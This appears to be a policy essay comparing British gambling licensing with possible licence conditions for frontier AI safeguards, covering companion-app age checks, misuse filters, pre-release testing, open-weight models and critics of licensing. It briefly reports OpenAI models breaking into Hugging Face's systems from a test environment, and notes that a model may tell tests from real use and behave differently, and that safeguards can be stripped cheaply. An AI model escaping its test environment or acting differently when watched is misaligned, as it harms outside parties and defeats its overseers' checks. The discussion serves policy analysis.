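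Someone independent has to check the safeguard testers' work, for example by retesting a random sample of the models they passed. A body like AISI could do this, and it is less work than testing every model. Retesting works for filters, where a second team can rerun the attacks. It is less reliable for a model's own conduct, because the model may be able to distinguish the second team's test from ordinary use as easily as it did the first.

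## Where would the gambling model work for frontier AI, and where would it fail?

The Gambling Commission had several advantages when it enforced age checks. It knew who held a licence, could revoke it, and could send a tester who posed as a child. Most adults passed the check once and had little reason to look for an unlicensed site. If a child got in, the operator could close the account and return the deposits. These advantages apply to some AI safeguards much more than to others.

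| Safeguard | Who could hold the licence | Customer's alternative | Where authorities could enforce the rule | What one failure could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check on a companion app | The company that runs the app | A laxer companion site or a general chatbot | App stores, payment companies, internet providers | Serious harm to one child |
| Misuse filter on a hosted model | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | A laxer hosted model or an open-weight one | The host's servers | At worst, help with an attack that kills many people |
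| Testing before release | The developer | The previous model or a rival's new one | The release itself | A dangerous model reaches every customer at once |
| Limit on the pace of training | The developer or the data centre's owner, though neither is selling anything yet | None at first, later a faster rival's model | Chips and data centres | A developer gains a secret lead or loses control of a model |

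### Age checks on companion apps

Among AI safeguards, an age check on a companion app is the closest match to the gambling case. A regulator could ask a 16-year-old to sign up, as the charity NCH did with gambling sites, and count the companies that let the child in. The harm from a mistake can be grave, as the lawsuits against Character.AI allege, but each mistake lets in only one child.

Enforcement would be harder than in gambling. A bookmaker takes deposits and pays out winnings, so it needs a payment company and its customers' real names. A companion site can offer its service for free without learning who its users are, and blocking payments would not keep teenagers off a free site. App stores could remove apps that don't check ages, but many companion services are websites, so the regulator would also need the power to have websites blocked.

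Unlike many AI laws, the rule couldn't exempt small companies, because some of the sites that recruited Character.AI's users were tiny. Adults may also be more reluctant to show a passport to a site where they have intimate conversations than to a bookmaker. An outside company could do the check instead and tell the site only whether the user is over 18.

### Misuse filters on hosted models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers is easy to find, and a regulator can buy access and test the filter by trying to get past it. If every hosted model had to meet the same standard, a biologist would have less reason to leave Claude for ChatGPT over a blocked question. The licence condition would also have to cover cloud companies that host other developers' open-weight models, because otherwise the biologist could get an unfiltered model just as conveniently.

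Foreign developers might comply with the licence conditions or leave the market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected companies to be most likely to apply European rules to products they sell elsewhere when the European market is large, customers keep buying despite the extra cost, and separate versions are expensive to maintain. By that reasoning, a filter would probably not spread far, because a developer can switch it on for one country and off for another. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more likely to spread, because a developer would have to train a second model to sell a version without that safeguard elsewhere.

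A licence could remove much of the disadvantage of adding safeguards first among companies that compete with hosted models. It could still leave none of those models safe enough for the most dangerous subjects, because testing can't rule out a jailbreak that thousands of people could copy.

### Testing before release

A common testing rule would make every developer wait, and a regulator would easily notice if one released a model early. The US government can take a hosted model off the market, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.

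The suspension therefore had the opposite effect to a common rule, because Anthropic lost sales over a weakness its rivals shared. The voluntary federal review that began with that month's executive order had a similar problem. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used the review to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Terms negotiated with one developer resemble an individual condition on a gambling licence, and they don't assure that developer that its rivals face the same terms.

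A general rule would have to say what counts as a new product. Carpenter (2024) considered whether governments could approve frontier models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and saw defining a new product as one of the weak points of the comparison. A medicine stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or weaken its filter. Another weak point Carpenter saw was that nobody can reliably estimate how likely the possible harms are.

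Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so it needs testing beforehand even more than a hosted one does. Amodei has called for compulsory tests of both, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

### Limits on the pace of training

A licence to sell gives a regulator no power over a developer that is still training its model. The government would need to license the training itself or require data centres to report it. Testers also can't pose as customers before the model is on sale, so inspectors would have to examine how the developer uses its chips.

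One secret violation could also undo the agreement. A bookmaker that skips its age checks for six months takes some customers from its rivals, but an AI developer that secretly trains for six months while its rivals wait may use the resulting model to build the next one and stay ahead. Each developer therefore needs strong evidence that the others, including those abroad, have stopped training.

Some proposals for frontier AI resemble arms control much more than gambling regulation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. A talk published by FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large training runs. The speaker considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure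 as penalties, and accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading developers may sincerely support a slower pace, but that the extra time would also help them strategically. That advantage is a reason not to let them write the limit, though not a reason to reject the policy.

### Open-weight models as unlicensed sellers

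Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to unlicensed casinos. Users can get them easily and avoid the friction a licence would impose. The developer may be abroad and may earn nothing from a particular user.

But a respectable business often has good reason to use an open-weight model, and rarely has one to use an unlicensed casino. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese models, and concluded that the models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the best American ones in quality.

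Little of this use passes through a seller, as two of the companies show. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

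A government therefore can't measure this movement by counting payments. The Gambling Commission can estimate visits to illegal casinos from web traffic, but a model on a company's own server has no public traffic. Users can also modify and rename a model before building it into another product, so a company using that product may not know it contains the model.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides the best evidence about safeguards in a model that anyone can download. When it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro for release in October 2026, it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept general coding tasks. It then compared the model with a version trained without those cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which gave a model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed software flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut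 its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of an older model and a rival.

| Open-weight model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. An attacker would still find the released model far more useful than the old one, and could also choose DeepSeek's model, which solves more of the tasks. Moonshot gave up an ability that a close rival kept, so it could lose some customers in computer security, though nobody has published figures on this.

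Ordinary customers have little reason to leave, because the released model scored 65.7% on a difficult coding test, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If Moonshot had added refusals instead, programmers would have noticed them more, and attackers could have removed them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Restoring missing knowledge is probably harder, because an attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it.

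According to Maier, Moonshot also doesn't want open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it said that K3.1 Pro was weaker than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this principle, stricter limits on what American developers release would also slow Moonshot's releases. Leakage would then be smaller than it looks, because the unlicensed alternative would improve more slowly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. However, neither company has a legal duty to American regulators to keep waiting.

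### Would stricter rules speed the move to open-weight models?

There is no direct evidence that safeguards have driven many companies to open-weight models, and price explains much more of the shift. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong said use of these models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said a cheaper model could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

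A licence would raise the price of hosted models. The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, which opposes such rules, cites an estimate that the European AI Act could add up to 17% to what a company spends on AI. The estimate predates ChatGPT and covers different duties, so it is only a rough guide. If a task costs $50 on a hosted model and $1 on an open-weight one, adding 17% would raise the hosted price to $58.50. A company already paying $49 more for the better model must value it highly, so most such companies would probably keep using it.

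Refusals and delays could matter more than price for some customers. A security company that needs working attacks to test its clients' networks can't pay more to avoid a strict filter. If it can't get vetted access, it may run Kimi or DeepSeek instead. In Kireyev and Vitorino's simulation, strict refusals also helped weaker open models compete for risky requests.

Companies that leave may not come back when the rules change. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. If a regulator tightened a filter by mistake and corrected it a year later, the customers it had driven away might already have rebuilt their products.

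A cloud company that offers both kinds of model could provide better evidence by counting how many security and biology companies moved from a hosted model to an open-weight one in the six months after the hosted model's developer tightened its filter. It could compare them with companies that used the same hosted model for other work, such as customer service. Both groups would have faced the same prices, so a larger shift among the security and biology companies would probably reflect the filter.

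### Where gambling offers little guidance

A gambler who moves to an unlicensed casino mostly risks their own money and their family's, whereas someone who moves to an unfiltered AI model may harm people who have never used it. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacks used an AI hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

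A high channelisation rate is weaker evidence of success for AI than for gambling. Suppose a filter condition applies to 100 customers and 97 stay with licensed developers. A casino regulator would consider a rate of 97% excellent, but an AI regulator would also need to know who the other three were. If they were chemists tired of blocked questions, the public lost little, whereas if one was planning an attack, the condition failed to stop the kind of user it most needed to stop. Determined attackers also have more reason than anyone else to leave licensed developers.

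An AI model can also do harm before its developer sells it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and a licence condition that applied only to sales wouldn't have covered that. Developers also use their newest models to write code and do research for months without any outside customer. A condition on internal use would have to apply from the developer's first run of the model, and inspectors would need access inside the company. The closest gambling equivalent would be a regulator that supervised a casino's software while programmers were still writing it.

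Governments buy AI from the developers they would license, whereas the Gambling Commission isn't a customer of the operators it licenses. As the Pentagon dispute showed, a government may want a developer to remove a safeguard rather than add one. If the officials who buy AI also decided who could sell it, a developer might accept a contract it would otherwise refuse, for fear of losing its licence. The agency that issues licences should therefore be separate from the departments that buy AI, and courts should be able to review its decisions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of licensing in the United States, says the government would also have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Without a clear definition, a developer wouldn't know when it had a right to a fair hearing.

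Foreign AI development raises a military concern that foreign gambling sites do not. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his main concern about AI is that an authoritarian government could build models more powerful than American ones and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks this risk is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. A licence that delayed American developers by a year while Chinese developers continued at full speed might leave its supporters worse off, even if no customers switched providers.

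However, China's government has its own reasons to restrict models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to let developers release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security, and keep the most sensitive within China. Such a policy would reduce leakage from the United States without limiting what the Chinese state could build.

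### Chips and cloud services instead of payments and websites

Blocking websites and payments, as Britain does with illegal casinos, works poorly against open-weight models. Someone who has already downloaded a model doesn't need the website again, and copies can spread through any file-sharing service.

Chips are harder to copy. Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the international leaders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese developers still mostly train their best models on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which they access through partners in other countries. The American export controls therefore hinder these developers, but they can partly get around them, much as gamblers get around payment blocking by switching to cryptocurrency.

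The largest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, they fill 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people have that at home, so most would have to rent it. Cloud companies could play the part that banks play in gambling if a government required them to identify customers who rent that much capacity and to filter any model they offer to the public as a ready-made service.

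This would be more intrusive than blocking payments to a list of illegal casinos. A cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's work, and a hospital or law firm would have good reason to object to that. The duty also wouldn't cover a smaller model that runs on a single powerful computer. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so cloud controls can delay access to a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it for long.

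In one test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 still lagged behind the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. But the House Homeland Security Committee describes a newer open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, that an American developer found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building software attacks. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

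### The case against licensing AI

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a government couldn't enforce licences for building advanced models, because malicious developers could ignore the requirement and training kept getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, a $100m training run would cost about $2.3m seven years later, and many more organisations could afford it. They thought licensing would delay the spread of advanced models by a few years at most.

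They have since reduced that estimate, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting access to dangerous abilities can gain a few months, because open-weight models soon have the same abilities. To achieve more, a government would have to restrict those models and decide which new ones developers could release. They fear that the government's powers would keep growing with each new technology.

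In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a researcher who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that a company with full access to a powerful model has far more power than people who can use only a filtered version. He said licensing would keep that power with a few companies and officials, and others would try to steal it or take control of it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, arguing that developing a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

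The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that last step, because OpenAI was only testing its models when they harmed an outside company. A government could accept Howard's distinction and still regulate what happens inside a laboratory by counting internal use as use. Howard also expected that people could avoid limits on computing power by linking ordinary gaming computers. But Chinese developers go to some trouble to get Blackwell chips, which suggests that gaming computers are still a poor substitute.

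The two main objections, that a licence can't be enforced and that it would concentrate power, also partly conflict. A licence that nobody can enforce won't keep competitors out, so it can't do much to concentrate power. Both objections could still hold if small, law-abiding companies obeyed the rule while foreign and criminal ones ignored it. That would probably leave fewer legitimate sellers and almost as many dangerous ones.

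Gambling offers some evidence that the fixed costs of safeguards favour big companies, as critics of AI licensing would expect. Some operators expected the 2019 age checks to cost them hundreds of thousands of pounds. A fixed cost of £300,000 is 3% of revenue for a company that earns £10m a year and 0.03% for one that earns £1bn.

But operators can also buy checks one customer at a time, so the cost grows with the business. If each age check cost 50 cents, the companion apps Seewa AI and Character.AI would each spend about two months' revenue on checking all their users. Seewa AI, with nearly 400 users and revenue of about $100 a month, would pay about $200. Character.AI, with 20 million users before its ban, would pay $10m, just under two months of its peak revenue.

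The biggest operators hold 70% of the British online gambling market, but it's unclear whether licensing made them bigger, since the mergers after 2014 may have had more to do with a new tax. Smaller operators also seem to have kept pace after the limits on slot stakes. Licensing has therefore left room for small companies, although it may have kept some from entering the market.

Fixed costs are more likely to be a problem in frontier AI than in gambling, because a start-up can't pay 50 cents a customer for a filter that took more than a year to build. A regulator could reduce the burden by letting small developers use a filter that another company had built and the regulator had tested. That would create the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor call monoculture, since anyone who defeated the shared filter would defeat it everywhere.

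Howard's concern about power has no real counterpart in gambling. A bookmaker with a large market share can't use its betting software to design weapons or influence what millions of people believe. Vetted access would let more people use a model's full abilities, but a company or an official would still decide who those people are.

These objections are much stronger against licences to train or publish models than against conditions on a service. Howard wanted governments to regulate applications, and requiring an age check on a companion app does that. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare, if governments do it well. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules on domestic applications broadly feasible but rules on frontier development much harder.

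Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks from any source. They want hospitals and power companies to use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience costs AI developers nothing, so no developer loses customers by supporting it.

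The penalty can reappear in DNA synthesis, though, where a company that screens orders more strictly than its rivals may lose impatient laboratories to them. The gambling model fits this case rather well, because the seller ships a physical product to an address, a tester can place a suspicious order, and a licence condition could require every seller to screen. An attacker with an open-weight model would still have to get past the screening, unless they could make the DNA themselves.

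### The parts of a workable condition

The gambling model justifies licence conditions for two of the four safeguards, age checks on companion apps and misuse filters on hosted models, though each would need a different condition.

| Part | Age check on companion apps | Misuse filter on hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Every companion service open to people in the country | Every company that hosts a sufficiently capable model for the public |
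| Required outcome | Refuse nearly all under-age testers and admit nearly all adults | Resist a set level of attack and stay under a cap on wrongly blocked requests |
| Test | Unannounced sign-ups by teenagers and adults | Unannounced attacks, repeated after major updates |
| Penalty | A fine, then removal from app stores and blocking | A fine and a deadline for repairs, then suspension |
| Plan for leakage | Action against sites that don't check | Vetted access, duties for cloud companies, better defences for likely targets |

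Lawmakers would have to decide which models are capable enough to need a filter. A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training is easy to apply, but as training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold will eventually be able to do what a model above it does today. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which models to examine, then apply the licence condition according to what each model can do in biology or computer security.

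The penalty also has to allow for the chance that nobody notices a breach. If a developer would earn an extra $20m a year with a weaker filter, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching it that year, the fine must be more than $80m to outweigh the gain. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison of independent AI evaluators with banking supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and an evaluator without that power behind it can only publish what it finds.

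Leakage is the hardest part to plan for. Some members of Congress want to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This could reduce dependence on China, and an American testing rule could at least cover the developers. But users can remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too, so the policy would do little to prevent misuse.

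Quick vetted access would probably do more to keep honest customers with licensed developers. If a security company can get approval in two days, it has little reason to spend months building its own system around Kimi. The regulator could publish how long applications take and how many it or the developers refuse, since long waits also put customers off.

No such plan will stop a determined attacker from using a model already on their own computer, so the likely victims need protection whatever the licence requires. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that focusing on controlling frontier models could distract governments from basics such as secure logins and protection against phishing. Those measures would help a bank whether the attacker used Claude, Kimi or no AI.
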